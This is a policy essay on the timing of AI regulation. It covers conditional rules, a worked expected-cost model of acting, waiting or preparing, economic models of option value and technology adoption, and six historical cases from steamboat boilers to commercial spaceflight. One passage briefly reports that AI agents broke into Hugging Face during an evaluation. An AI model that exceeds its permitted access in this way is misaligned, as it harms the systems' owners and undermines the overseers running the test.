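People who doubt that AI will become dangerous should find an if-then rule easy to accept, because they expect the condition never to be met. But they may fear that officials will interpret the condition loosely, so their support could depend on who decides whether it has been met and how quickly a court can overrule that decision.

California and New York have imposed disclosure duties without waiting for a catastrophe, but legislatures have been less willing to create powers to intervene. Winter and Bullock say people in Washington have treated Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal's bill for federal model evaluations as a political message with little chance of passing. The FRONTIER Act, one of the 2026 bills, does include a suspension power. Executive orders are a fragile substitute for legislation. Officials abandoned the Commerce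 Department's proposed reporting rule after Trump revoked the Biden order it was based on.

Courts might strike down broad and flexible powers even if Congress gave them to an agency. Winter and Bullock note that the Supreme Court has recently limited how much rule-making Congress can hand to agencies. A narrow power with a specific condition would probably be safer legally, but it would become outdated sooner.

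The more serious objection is that a government might abuse its powers. Winter and Bullock cite the dispute between Anthropic and the Department of War, as the Trump administration calls the Defense Department. They say the government appeared to be using powers meant for foreign adversaries and wartime emergencies to punish an American company for its position in a contract negotiation. But they add that a government might need to take the same kinds of action quickly in a real emergency.

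For this reason they left expanded emergency powers out of their proposals. They would rather have elected politicians oversee the agencies, and require governments to use AI systems that refuse illegal orders. Bullock (2026) admits he can't promise that nobody will abuse the new authorities.

This caution leaves a gap in their strategy. Reports, whistleblowers and tests may reveal that a model is dangerous, but they can't stop a company from using it. If the danger is urgent, the government will probably use its existing powers, as it did in June 2026 with export controls against Anthropic's models. A statute could instead set the condition for a suspension, give the company a prompt appeal and end the order after a few weeks unless a court extended it. That would protect companies better than the current arrangement only if the statute also stopped officials from using the older powers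 to get around it.

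## When waiting is worth its cost: a worked calculation

People who disagree about whether to act, wait or prepare often assume different numbers without writing them down. A small model can make the numbers explicit. The figures here are invented for illustration and don't estimate the danger of any real AI system.

Suppose a legislature is considering a rule for a technology that is dangerous with probability p. Let c be the cost of the rule, and D the loss if the harm comes before any rule is in force. If the legislature acts now, it incurs c and prevents the harm. If it waits until it knows whether the technology is dangerous, it incurs nothing if the technology is safe. If the technology is dangerous, it incurs c for a late rule, and the harm comes first with probability h.

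Waiting therefore has an expected cost of p(hD + c). Acting now is cheaper when

phD > (1 − p)c, or equivalently D/c > (1 − p)/(ph).

In the first version, the left side is the expected loss from being late, and the right side is what the legislature can expect to save by not regulating something harmless. With p = 0.1 and h = 0.2, the threshold is 45, so acting now is worthwhile only if the harm would cost more than 45 times as much as the rule. For a disaster that just reached the $1 billion mark in California's SB 53, the rule would have to cost less than about $22 million.

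Much of the dispute about timing concerns p, h, c and D. Ball's doubts about uncontrolled dangerous models are mainly reasons to think p is low, and his confidence in fast emergency action is a reason to think h is low. Dickinson and Frazier's warnings about rules that linger are a reason to think c is larger, and Bostrom's argument is about D.

The model is a poor guide when D is almost unlimited. If the harm were a billion times the cost of the rule, a one-in-200-million chance that the danger is real would justify acting now. Nobody can estimate a probability that small, and the same reasoning would support a rule against almost any imaginable catastrophe.

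### How speed changes the answer

The value of h depends on how the legislative lag, L, compares with the average warning time, T. If the harm is equally likely to strike in any month after the first visible sign, given that it hasn't struck already, then h = 1 − exp(−L/T). The table shows h for a lag of 24 months.

| Average warning time | Chance that harm comes first (h) | Threshold for D/c if p = 0.1 | Threshold for D/c if p = 0.01 |
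|---|---|---|---|
| 120 months | 0.18 | 50 | 546 |
| 24 months | 0.63 | 14 | 157 |
| 12 months | 0.86 | 10 | 114 |

Shorter warning strengthens the case for acting now, but only up to a point. Even if the harm always arrived before the law, the threshold would be 9 when p is 0.1, because there would still be a 90 percent chance that the rule was unnecessary. Someone who puts p at 0.01 and expects 12 months of warning should also be more reluctant to act than someone who puts p at 0.1 and expects ten years. Evidence that AI progress has sped up will therefore not persuade people who think the danger is probably imaginary. If progress doubled in speed, cutting the average warning from 36 months to 18, the threshold at p = 0.1 would fall from about 18 to about 12. Doubling p to 0.2 and keeping the warning at 36 months would lower it to about 8.

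The formula also assumes that warning times vary a lot. With an average warning time of 36 months and a lag of 24 months, it gives h = 0.49, because many harms arrive well before the average. If every warning time were exactly 36 months, the law would always be in time and h would be zero. A legislature would want to know how much warning times vary as well as their average.

### What preparation buys

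Now suppose the government can spend k = 0.2c on preparation, which cuts h from 0.2 to 0.05. It still passes the full rule only if the technology proves dangerous. The table gives the expected cost of each choice when p = 0.1 and c = 1.

| | D = 100 | D = 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Act now | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Wait | 2.1 | 0.7 |
| Prepare | 0.8 | 0.45 |

Preparing has the lowest expected loss when D is between about 13 and 140 times c. Below that range, the harm is too small to justify preparing. Above it, even a 5 percent chance of being late is too great a risk, and the legislature should act now.

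Preparation also does well when nobody knows p. If D is 100 and p turns out to be 0.01 rather than 0.1, waiting costs 0.21, preparing costs 0.26 and acting costs 1.0, so a government that prepared would have wasted very little. People whose estimates of p differ tenfold could therefore still agree to prepare, which is the best argument for preparation in the model.

But the assumed cut in h is generous, because under the formula above it requires reducing a 24-month lag to about five and a half months. A power already in statute might achieve that, but Winter and Bullock's package might not, because it leaves out new emergency powers. If the danger came faster, with 12 months of average warning, the government would have to respond within about 19 days to keep h at 0.05. If it took five and a half months, h would be 0.37, and with D = 100 preparing would cost about 4.0, four times as much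 as acting now.

### When the first rule is wrong

The calculation so far assumes that an early rule works perfectly, which few first laws do. Let e be the probability that it works. If it fails, suppose the legislature is back where it would have been had it waited, but with c already spent. Then ep replaces p in the threshold formula. If the rule has an even chance of working, it is worth only as much as a perfect rule against a danger half as likely, and with the original numbers the threshold rises from 45 to 95.

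What a failed rule does to the next one matters even more. Take D = 100, c = 1 and e = 0.5, so that waiting costs 2.1 as before:

- If the failed rule has no effect on how fast the legislature can replace it, acting now costs 2.05, almost the same as waiting.
- If companies and agencies have adapted to the failed rule and resist a new one, h might rise to 0.3. Acting now then costs 2.55, and waiting is better.
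- If the failed rule has trained staff and produced useful reports, h might fall to 0.05. Acting now then costs 1.3, and waiting is worse.

This is where Hadfield, who expects disclosure to build a competent agency, disagrees with Dickinson and Frazier, who expect a bad statute to survive. A low-cost reporting duty avoids part of this disagreement. If the duty costs 0.2 and has the third effect, it is the preparation in the earlier table, and it costs less than an ambitious early rule that produces the same information.

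An early rule can also restrict something harmless. If the legislature repeals it soon enough to avoid half its cost, the threshold in the original calculation falls from 45 to 22.5. A sunset clause would therefore be worth having, provided the legislature doesn't renew the rule out of habit.

Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2023), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, design a policy around what the regulator can learn from it. The regulator first decides whether a developer may release an algorithm immediately or must test it in a sandbox, a restricted trial such as beta testing. After the trial, the regulator decides whether to allow its release. In their model, a tax on harm doesn't achieve the best outcome, because developers disagree about the risks and the regulator can't observe each developer's expectations.

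### What economists mean by option value

The saving from not regulating a harmless technology is an example of option value, the benefit of keeping a choice open until more is known. *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) introduced the idea for decisions such as whether to develop wild land. *Quasi-Option Value* (Fisher and Hanemann, 1985) sets out a two-period model in which development is irreversible. The planner knows the first-period benefit of development from the start and will have learned the second-period benefit by the time that period begins.

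Suppose development earns 10 now, and later has an 80 percent chance of earning 50 and a 20 percent chance of losing 100. The later period is worth 20 on average, so a planner who ignores the chance to learn compares 30 for developing now with 20 for developing later, and develops now. A planner who expects to learn the outcome first will develop later only if it is a gain, so waiting is worth 80 percent of 50, or 40. The quasi-option value is the difference between 40 and 20, and it justifies waiting here because it raises the value of waiting above the 30 from developing now.

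Waiting would not be worthwhile if development earned 25 now, because developing immediately would then be worth 45. Arrow and Fisher insisted that an irreversible action can still be the right one. Irreversibility makes the action less attractive, but the planner has to weigh that against the benefits.

In AI policy, both sides can appeal to this argument. Developers can't take back model weights once they publish them, which favours delaying release, but a law may be nearly as hard to withdraw, which favours delaying legislation. *Optimal Timing Problems in Environmental Economics* (Pindyck, 2001) includes both kinds of irreversibility in one model, as unrecoverable policy costs and permanent environmental damage. The economist Charles Sims writes that sunk costs and political inflexibility often have a larger effect in environmental policy than irreversible damage does. That supports caution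 about new laws, though it comes from a field where damage often builds up slowly. Sims's model adds a tipping point that triggers irreversible damage, which is closer to what people fear from AI.

### Learning by waiting and learning by use

Arrow and Fisher assumed that information arrives whether or not anyone develops the land. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, make a similar assumption about a technology such as generative AI. In their model, each sector of the economy can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have many harmful uses, which they call a "disaster", and some sectors that adopted it may then be unable to switch back. Society learns only from the passage of time, and each year without a disaster makes people more confident that none is coming.

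The worked example starts with a 20 percent probability of disaster, which is double the median estimate of existential risk in a survey of AI experts. The estimate was doubled to include lesser harms. The example assumes that if a disaster is coming, it takes 20 years on average to arrive. Under its formula, 20 years without a disaster would lower the probability to about 8 percent, and 40 years would lower it to about 3 percent. The example also assumes that half the sectors using the technology can't switch back, and that the damage in each is one to five times what the sector produces.

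The best course under these assumptions is to adopt the technology gradually, starting with the sectors where it could do the least damage. With the old technology improving by 2 percent a year, full adoption should take about 40 years if the new one improves by 2.6 percent a year, and almost 60 if it improves by 3.8 percent.

Counterintuitively, a better technology can warrant slower adoption. The potential damage grows with the technology's capabilities, and faster growth puts more of the benefit in the future, so a short delay sacrifices relatively little of it. But when the potential damage is small compared with the output, faster growth justifies faster adoption.

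Companies in the model adopt too quickly because they bear only part of the damage. A separate tax for each sector could correct this but would require detailed knowledge of the harms. Acemoglu and Lensman show that a simpler policy can still be better than no regulation. It lets low-damage sectors use the technology freely and keeps it out of the others until the risk has fallen.

Acemoglu and Lensman warn readers to interpret their conclusions with caution, and 40 or 60 years is not a timetable for AI. Their model is a poor fit for the fastest dangers for two reasons. It requires the new technology to improve more slowly than the rate at which people discount the future, 4 percent a year in the example, which rules out anything like an intelligence explosion. It also limits use by ordinary sectors, so it is little help with a harm that starts inside a developer.

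Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, assumes instead that people can discover a harm only by using the technology, and that the more they use it in the first of two periods, the more likely they are to discover the harm before the second. If society can still withdraw the technology, this favours adopting it sooner.

Suppose that the harm, if it exists, is four times the benefit, and that the second period counts for 90 percent as much as the first. Without a chance to learn, society should adopt the technology only if the probability of harm is below 25 percent. With learning, the payoffs in Gans's model justify full adoption up to about 39 percent. Between 25 and 39 percent, the first period brings a loss on average, which society accepts because it will then know whether to keep using the technology in the second.

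If society can't withdraw the technology, the same payoffs favour a partial trial. At a 20 percent probability of harm, society should adopt about 69 percent of what it could, instead of everything. At 26 percent, it should adopt about 47 percent, instead of nothing. Learning makes an optimist more careful and can make a mild pessimist more willing to experiment. In *The Right Way to Regulate AI* (2024), an article for a general audience, Gans recommended small-scale experiments rather than a pause.

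Acemoglu and Lensman's model assumes that society can discover a technology's harms without putting it on the market, which Gans calls "lab learning". He thinks this works best when the laboratory resembles real use, as it does for many physical products, and less well when the harm depends on how people respond. A test of a new social media algorithm might find no short-term harm and miss how the algorithm changes behaviour once millions of people use it.

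Fisher and Hanemann had already drawn this distinction for land, between what can be learned only by developing it and what can be learned while leaving it intact. Only drilling can show whether there is oil under the seabed off California, but biologists can study the medicinal value of wild plants without clearing the forest. Fisher and Hanemann thought the second kind of case was often more relevant to environmental decisions. Frontier AI includes both kinds, since developers can test whether a model helps with biological weapons before they release it, but patterns of fraud emerge mostly once people use it. Testing can also cause harm, as when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an evaluation.

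*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) allows for both kinds of learning. In its model, a company decides how far to scale up a technology that may be good or bad, and it can't scale back down. The company may know more than the regulator, and it is more willing to gamble than society because it captures much of the gain or escapes some of the harm. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that a cap on how fast the company can scale, which the regulator adjusts as information arrives, gives the best guaranteed result whatever the company knows or wants. If such a company chooses to scale more slowly than the cap allows, society has reason to welcome that choice.

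The cap also solves a commitment problem, because the regulator never reaches a point where another policy would clearly do better and so has no reason to abandon the cap midway. But the proof assumes that the regulator wants what society wants and can see how far the company has scaled. The second assumption is doubtful when a model is still in internal use. Koh and Sanguanmoo leave open where to set the cap and how to enforce it.

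They also judge that the 2023 call for a six-month pause "seems premature" in hindsight, because more powerful systems had caused no significant harm and had taught people a great deal. They wrote this in June 2026, a month before the attack on Hugging Face. The attack weakens the first reason, though it doesn't prove that a pause in 2023 would have helped.

### What the model needs from the record

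None of these models can be used to estimate how long a legislature takes to act, and past laws offer the most direct evidence. The relevant lag runs until a rule is enforceable, so counting only the months until a law is signed would underestimate h. Warning time is harder to observe because, even when the date of a harm is known, people will disagree about which earlier event should have counted as the first sign.

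The quality of early rules is even harder to measure, because when a disaster doesn't happen, the rule may not be the reason. Corrections are easier to track through amendments, repeals and expired clauses. A researcher would still have to check whether the legislature was fixing a fault that the rule had exposed or yielding to lobbyists, since only the first kind of revision improves the next rule.

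## How legislatures handled earlier fast-moving technologies

Legislatures differed widely in how long they took to act on six fast-changing technologies, from steamboats to private spaceflight, and in whether they later corrected their mistakes.

### Steamboat boilers

Americans knew that steamboat boilers could explode long before Congress acted. In 1824 the *Aetna* blew up in New York harbour and killed 13 people. A House bill for an inquiry into banning high-pressure boilers died soon after leaving committee. In 1830 the *Helen McGregor* exploded near Memphis, killing about 60, and another bill failed in 1832. *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux* (Langlois, Denault and Kimenyi, 1994), an unpublished draft about the western rivers, describes these early years as a series of reactions to spectacular accidents.

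Some states acted first. Alabama required inspections in 1826, and five other states followed over the next decade. But a state could regulate only travel within its borders, and Invention & Technology's *The Future Of An Explosion* calls these laws virtually ineffective.

After the 1830 disaster, Congress paid for research through a Treasury grant to the Franklin Institute in Philadelphia to find out why boilers exploded. One historian considers it the first federal grant for science. Between 1831 and 1836 the Institute's team ran experiments that included blowing up boilers in a quarry. They disproved a popular theory that water in a boiler broke down into hydrogen and oxygen and that the hydrogen then exploded. The Institute printed only 500 separate copies of the report, and few people on the rivers knew of it.

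In April 1838 the steamboat *Moselle* exploded near Cincinnati and killed 151 people. That July, 14 years after the *Aetna* explosion, Congress passed a law that required boiler inspections twice a year but gave inspectors no criteria for them. To prevent conflicts of interest, Congress barred anyone with a stake in manufacturing engines or boilers from serving as an inspector. But it had boat owners pay the inspectors $5 per inspection, their only income from the job. Many inspections were perfunctory and some were fraudulent.

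The 1838 law also relied on the courts. It treated an explosion as evidence of negligence and exposed crews to manslaughter charges, but few victims sued, partly because many owners had little money to pay damages. Some questions about the law stayed open for years. In January 1853, a federal court in New York held in *United States v. Farnham* that prosecutors could convict a captain without showing wilful misconduct.

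On 30 August 1852 the U.S. Congress passed a second law, which replaced the weak earlier inspections with a federal inspection service. The law limited working pressure to 110 pounds per square inch, and inspectors had to test each boiler every year by filling it with water at one and a half times its working pressure. Inspectors also licensed engineers and pilots, and each boiler had to have a safety valve in a locked case so that nobody could tamper with it. Western boat owners supported the change, not least because the government would now pay for inspections.

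The table gives average annual rates on the western rivers, calculated from the data of Langlois and colleagues.

| Period | Explosions per billion person-miles | Deaths from explosions per billion person-miles |
|---|---|---|
| 1833–37 | 23 | 221 |
| 1839–43 | 10 | 83 |
| 1848–52 | 8 | 105 |
| 1853–57 | 2 | 19 |
| 1858–60 | 2 | 42 |

Both laws look successful here partly because boats had been getting safer since the 1820s. When Langlois and colleagues allow for that trend, they find no significant effect from the 1838 law and a large one from the 1852 law. They estimate that without the 1852 law there would have been 9.5 explosions per billion person-miles in 1853, compared with the actual 2.2. By 1860 the estimated rate without the law had fallen to 3.7, compared with an actual rate of 2.2, because better equipment and management would have prevented many explosions anyway. A new pump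 that kept water flowing into the boiler while a boat was docked had also spread shortly before 1852, and the statistics can't fully separate its effect from the law's.

Supporters of the law soon claimed more than this. In a letter to Scientific American's *The New Steamboat Law*, a man who had campaigned for the law reported that no passenger had died on the Mississippi and its tributaries in its first seven months. The figures of Langlois and colleagues imply that explosions killed about 238 people in 1852, about 10 in 1853 and about 114 in 1854, so the first year alone was a misleading measure of the law's effect.

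The law also did more to prevent boiler explosions than other fatal steamboat accidents. The Waterways Journal's *Subchapter M Is the Latest in a Series of Marine Regulatory Systems* (2018) puts steamboat deaths in the eight years after the act at 65 percent of the earlier total, a much smaller fall than in explosions, though traffic was growing. In 1860 collisions killed 308 people, 300 of them on the *Lady Elgin* on Lake Michigan. That was more than twice the number killed in explosions, according to figures an inspector gave Scientific American. The U.S. Congress passed another steamboat act in February 1871.

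People who want to regulate early and learn can cite Congress, which passed a weak law in 1838, saw it fail and wrote a better one. But the correction took 14 years, and the first law produced little of the knowledge behind the second; more came from experiments and accidents. In 1849 the Commissioner of Patents printed 10,000 copies of a report that summarised the Franklin Institute's findings at length, and Langlois and colleagues suspect that such federal research may have saved more lives than the inspections did.

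The new inspection service also made mistakes. *The Practical Engineers' Rebellion* (Bernhardt, 2008) describes how working engineers rebelled against the Evans safety guard, which the Treasury introduced under the 1852 act.

### Recombinant DNA

Recombinant DNA is DNA that scientists make by joining pieces from different organisms. The first alarm came in the summer of 1971, over an experiment planned in Paul Berg's laboratory at Stanford. Yi (2025) describes how Berg's student Janet Mertz proposed to put DNA from a tumour virus into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. A colleague telephoned Berg to object.

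In 1974 a National Academy of Sciences panel chaired by Berg asked scientists to postpone certain recombinant DNA experiments, and they did. Nobody had been hurt, and nobody knew whether anybody would be. About 150 people met in February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre in California, to decide what to do next. Fredrickson (1991), who directed the National Institutes of Health (NIH) at the time of the dispute, recounts the argument in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*. Several scientists wanted no restrictions. Others wanted strict containment for almost everything, although the experiments they thought most dangerous were also the ones that would reveal the level of risk.

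On the last morning they voted overwhelmingly to resume work with safeguards, and four or five people opposed the final statement. An NIH committee adopted the statement as interim rules the next day. Full guidelines followed in June 1976 and set four levels of laboratory containment, matched to the estimated risk of each experiment.

The NIH guidelines on recombinant DNA research were conditions of funding, and no legislature had voted on them. A laboratory that ignored them could lose its NIH money. Other federal agencies adopted the same guidelines for research they paid for. According to Johnson (1982), in *The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines*, a briefing for Congress, most companies complied voluntarily, while the National Library of Medicine's *The Controversy over the Regulation of Recombinant DNA Research, 1975-1981* credits federal agencies with making them comply. Either way, there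 were few private laboratories to oversee.

The city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, home of Harvard and MIT, held crowded hearings on recombinant DNA research on 23 June and 7 July 1976, and at the second it voted 5–4 for a three-month "good faith" moratorium on the riskier experiments, as Science for the People's *Current Opinion* reported. The council also appointed a citizens' review board. The board heard 75 hours of testimony and unanimously concluded that the research could go ahead under rules slightly stricter than the NIH's, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Testing ‘God’s Law’*.

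The Cambridge City Council turned almost all of the board's recommendations into law in February 1977, about seven months after the moratorium vote. Mayor Alfred Vellucci, who had fought the research, voted for the ordinance. Its requirements included that each institution prepare a manual of its procedures (Cambridge City Council, 1977). The ordinance evidently did not drive the biotechnology industry away. Cambridge Day credits the city's debate with the later boom in biotechnology companies there, though being close to Harvard and MIT probably mattered more.

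The Environmental Law Reporter (1977) wrote that there was nearly a consensus that federal legislation would eventually control the research, and that the open questions were its scope and strictness. Senator Edward Kennedy's bill for a commission to study new science had passed the Senate in May 1976 and died in the House. *Germ-Line Gene Editing and Congressional Reaction in Context* (Spivak, Cohen and Adashi, 2017) counts 14 more bills by the end of 1978. The proposals ranged from licensing laboratories to a total moratorium pending a risk assessment. One bill in each chamber cleared committee, but neither reached the floor.

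Part of the reason was personal hostility between the chairman of a House committee and the chairman of its subcommittee, according to Xconomy's *Amid Gene Editing Worry, A Return To Biotech’s 1st “Asilomar Moment”* (2015). People also disagreed about preemption. Harvard lobbied for a federal law that would override local rules like those in Cambridge, and withdrew its support from one bill when an amendment weakened that provision, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Red Tape and DNA*. Officials considered using an existing public health power instead, which would have worked legally, but many thought it would set a bad precedent.

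The evidence was changing too. Sullivan reported in *Legislative the Laboratories* that some of the scientists who had first raised the alarm about recombinant DNA research now believed they could do it safely, and were working to block the strictest provisions. By 1978 the NIH considered its guidelines unnecessarily restrictive. It relaxed them that December, and in July 1981 it exempted most experiments that used a weakened laboratory strain of *E. coli*, which appeared in about 80 percent of all studies. But in 1982 its advisory committee voted 17–3 to keep the guidelines mandatory for institutions with NIH funding.

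If Congress had passed one of the 1977 bills, it might have had to repeal parts of it within two or three years. This supports waiting to legislate, but it also supports early rules that an agency can revise without a new statute. The NIH had preferred guidelines to a law for that reason.

Nobody has traced an epidemic to recombinant DNA research, but Fredrickson thinks it is unfair to judge the Asilomar conference by that fact, because the participants could not have known it. The precautions did disrupt research. One leading Harvard biologist moved his work to a laboratory in New York, and other scientists went abroad.

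### Human embryo research in Britain

The first baby conceived by in vitro fertilisation (IVF) was born in England in July 1978. The technique also let scientists study human embryos outside the body, and Britain had no law on how long they could keep one or what they could do with it. In 1982 the government appointed a committee under the philosopher Mary Warnock, which reported in July 1984.

The committee proposed a statutory licensing authority and a limit on embryo research of 14 days after fertilisation. Around the fifteenth day, a line of cells called the primitive streak appears, after which the embryo can no longer split into twins. The limit was a compromise, since some members opposed any research on embryos, but an inspector could check it by counting days.

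When the committee proposed the 14-day limit in 1984, no laboratory could keep an embryo alive for nearly that long. Scientists came close only in 2016, when two teams grew embryos for about 13 days. The limit is therefore a rare example of a successful rule about a future scenario. It worked partly because the committee could define the line precisely without knowing how anyone would reach it.

Parliament took six more years to turn the report into law. In February 1985 the House of Commons voted 238–66 for a private member's bill that would have effectively banned embryo research, but the bill ran out of parliamentary time. Meanwhile the Medical Research Council and the Royal College of Obstetricians and Gynaecologists set up a voluntary licensing body, which gave doctors and scientists some years to show how licensing worked. In April 1990 the Commons voted 364–193 to allow embryo research.

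The Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act became law in November 1990, and the new authority took over licensing in August 1991, 13 years after the first IVF birth. The Act made keeping an embryo beyond the 14-day limit a crime punishable by up to ten years in prison.

The 14-day limit has lasted better than the Act's definition of an embryo, which referred to fertilisation. Scientists later learned to clone mammals without fertilisation, by putting the nucleus of an adult cell into an egg. On 15 November 2001 the High Court ruled that the Act did not cover embryos made this way. Parliament banned reproductive cloning within three weeks. Higher courts later reversed the ruling.

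Parliament revised other parts more slowly. It approved regulations in 2001 that allowed stem cell research and passed a wider reform in 2008. The 2008 reform let ministers permit a treatment for inherited mitochondrial disease later, if Parliament approved the detailed regulations. Parliament approved them in 2015, after several scientific reviews.

Britain's regulation of embryo research is good evidence for preparing powers in advance, and for having an expert authority decide individual applications under limits set by elected politicians. It is weaker evidence that this can be done quickly. Britain could take 13 years because slow legislation put nobody in immediate danger.

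### The commercial internet

Congress passed Section 230, the internet's best-known liability law, less than nine months after the court ruling that prompted it. In May 1995 a New York court held that the online service Prodigy could be liable for a user's defamatory post, largely because it screened posts for offensive content. An earlier court had found a rival that did not screen posts not liable, so under the two rulings a company was safer if it ignored what its users wrote. Two congressmen, Christopher Cox and Ron Wyden, proposed a measure to change this. The House approved it 420–4 in August, and President Clinton signed it in February 1996 as part of a larger telecommunications act.

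Section 230 fixed a real problem, but Congress could not foresee the industry that would grow up under the law. Facebook started in 2004, YouTube in 2005 and Twitter in 2006. A federal appeals court had already read the law broadly in 1997, when it held that AOL was not liable for a user's defamatory posts even after the victim had told the company about them. Other courts adopted the same reading.

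The most important exception came in April 2018, 22 years after the original law, when Congress exposed websites to more lawsuits and prosecutions over sex trafficking. It is unclear whether this helped. Federal agents seized Backpage, the website that prompted the bill, a few days before the bill became law. The Government Accountability Office reported in 2021 that prosecutors had used the new federal offence only once.

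Section 230 stayed in force while the technology changed, which makes it a strong example for people who want legislatures to wait. But it was also an early decision to leave most of the industry alone, because it protected companies from liability. If Congress had waited in 1996, courts would have kept working out the law case by case, as Dickinson and Frazier prefer, perhaps with worse results for services that tried to moderate. We don't know how many useful websites would have failed without the protection.

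### Financial derivatives

A derivative is a contract whose value depends on something else, such as an interest rate or whether a borrower repays a loan. By the late 1990s banks traded most of them privately, and no regulator could see the whole market. In May 1998 Brooksley Born, who chaired the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), published a long list of questions about whether this market needed new rules. Although she proposed no rule, the Treasury, the Federal Reserve and the Securities and Exchange Commission objected because they feared that asking the questions would cast doubt on the legality of existing contracts.

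That September a hedge fund called Long-Term Capital Management, which held enormous derivative positions, nearly collapsed. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York arranged for 14 banks and securities firms to put in about $3.6 billion. The next month Congress temporarily barred the CFTC from writing new rules for these contracts. In December 2000 it exempted most of the market from CFTC regulation and from state gambling laws that might have applied instead.

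The face value of privately traded derivatives worldwide grew from about $95 trillion at the end of 2000 to about $673 trillion in June 2008. Face value greatly overstates the money at risk, but much of the risk went unmonitored. The insurer AIG had promised to compensate banks for losses on mortgage investments and could not raise the cash when those investments lost value. In September 2008 the Federal Reserve lent AIG $85 billion, and the government's commitments later reached about $182 billion.

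Congress passed the Dodd-Frank Act in July 2010, 22 months after the worst of the financial crisis began. The act required companies to report derivatives trades and to send many of them through clearing houses, which stand between buyer and seller and demand collateral from both. The first clearing requirements did not take effect until March 2013. In December 2014 Congress repealed most of a provision that would have pushed some derivatives trading out of insured banks.

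Most members of the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which Congress set up, called the 2000 derivatives law a key turning point on the way to the financial crisis. Four of the ten members dissented, and one of them mainly blamed government housing policy. Derivatives spread and hid the losses from the fall in house prices, though they probably did not cause the fall.

Of the six cases, this one is the hardest to square with the belief that governments respond once they see a clear danger. Counting from the hedge fund, Congress had ten years of warning, and it spent part of that time preventing the regulator from finding out more. It had time to act, but the officials and companies who understood the market best were confident that the market could regulate itself, and they persuaded Congress of this.

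### Commercial human spaceflight

In 2004 *SpaceShipOne* made the first privately funded crewed flight into space. Congress wanted an industry to follow, and that December it passed a law that for eight years barred the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) from issuing most rules to protect the people on board. The FAA could still protect people on the ground. Passengers had to receive a written account of the risks and accept them. Supporters called the eight years a "learning period", because regulators would use the time to learn what good rules would look like.

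The law let the FAA restrict a design or practice before the period ended if it had killed or seriously injured someone on board, or nearly done so. In October 2014, Virgin Galactic's *SpaceShipTwo* broke up over California during a test flight, killing the co-pilot, Michael Alsbury. Investigators found that he had unlocked part of the tail too early, and that the company that built the craft had not guarded against such a simple human error. The law allowed the FAA to respond with new restrictions but did not require it to, and the agency wrote no general passenger-safety rule.

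Congress has repeatedly extended the learning period, from 2012 to 2015, then to 2023, and after some short extensions to January 2028. The usual reason was that there had been too little experience to justify rules, which was true. Congress had set the period in years, but regulators needed experience from actual flights, and Blue Origin did not fly its first paying passenger until July 2021, more than 16 years after the law passed.

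They have still learned some things. The FAA published recommended safety practices in 2014 and updated them in 2023. A Blue Origin rocket failed in September 2022 with nobody on board, and its escape system worked. Under its existing power to protect the public, the FAA required 21 corrective actions before the next flight.

Space tourism modestly supports the case for waiting to regulate, because passengers are few, they know they are taking a risk, and an accident harms hardly anyone else. But Congress keeps extending its temporary ban on rules, which is starting to look like a permanent exemption. The extensions show that a sunset clause can fail even when it applies to a ban on rules and not to the rules themselves.

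### What the six cases have in common

The table counts the first warning from a specific event, and someone who chose a different event would get a different delay.

| Technology | First clear warning | First legislative decision | Main correction | Result | Position it helps most |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steamboat boilers | 1824 explosion | Weak inspections, 1838 | Federal inspection service, 1852 | Far fewer explosions after 1852 | Regulate and learn, though slowly |
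| Recombinant DNA | Planned experiment, 1971 | No federal statute; NIH guidelines, 1976 | Five revisions by 1982 | Research continued, with no known epidemic | Legislatures wait while an agency acts early |
| Embryo research | First IVF birth, 1978 | Licensing and 14-day limit, 1990 | 2001, 2008 and 2015 | Research under licence; the limit still stands | Prepare in advance |
| Internet liability | Court ruling, 1995 | Liability shield, 1996 | Sex trafficking exception, 2018 | Industry grew; the shield outlived its context | Wait, because first laws persist |
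| Derivatives | Hedge fund rescue, 1998 | Exemption from regulation, 2000 | Dodd-Frank Act, 2010 | Losses spread in the 2008 crisis | Act before the harm |
| Human spaceflight | First private flight, 2004 | Bar on most passenger rules, 2004 | None yet; the bar runs to 2028 | One death in a test flight, few passengers | Wait, weakly |

The cases differ most in how quickly anyone could revise the first decision. The NIH, which needed no vote in Congress, revised its guidelines five times in six years. Corrections that needed a new act of Congress took 10, 14 and 22 years. Britain falls between the two because Parliament could change some rules by approving regulations instead of passing a new act.

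This comparison is slightly too favorable to agencies, because most of the NIH's changes loosened the rules, which the scientists subject to them wanted. Tightening rules is harder, and Congress did it for boilers and derivatives only after many people had died or lost their savings. The British cloning ban is an exception, but it had few powerful opponents.

Legislatures rarely lacked warning. They had 14 years between the *Aetna* steamboat explosion and the first steamboat law, and ten between the rescue of the hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management and the financial crisis. In these two cases, legislators' willingness to act would have helped more than faster institutions. The same unwillingness would matter more if frontier AI gives only one or two years of warning.

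### Why they cannot settle the matter

Six famous cases are a biased sample. People remember a technology because it led to a disaster, a public panic or a great industry. Langlois and colleagues describe a "bias of the spectacular" in how the public judges danger, and the same bias affects the choice of historical examples. Few people write about dull rules that worked or technologies that legislators were right to ignore. Five of the six cases are also American. A fairer test would choose new technologies by a neutral standard, such as the first patents in each field, and then check how many needed early rules and how many got them.

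Even a fair sample would leave out the danger that worries Bostrom most, because none of these technologies, as it turned out, could have ended humanity. Congress could still hold hearings and pass a law after the worst steamboat explosion and the worst week of the financial crisis. Nobody could write the history of a technology that left no survivors, so the record will always make trial and error look safer than it might be. Recombinant DNA comes closest to the kind of risk Bostrom describes, since scientists feared an epidemic they could not stop. But that fear was apparently mistaken, so the case can't show what happens when such a fear is right.

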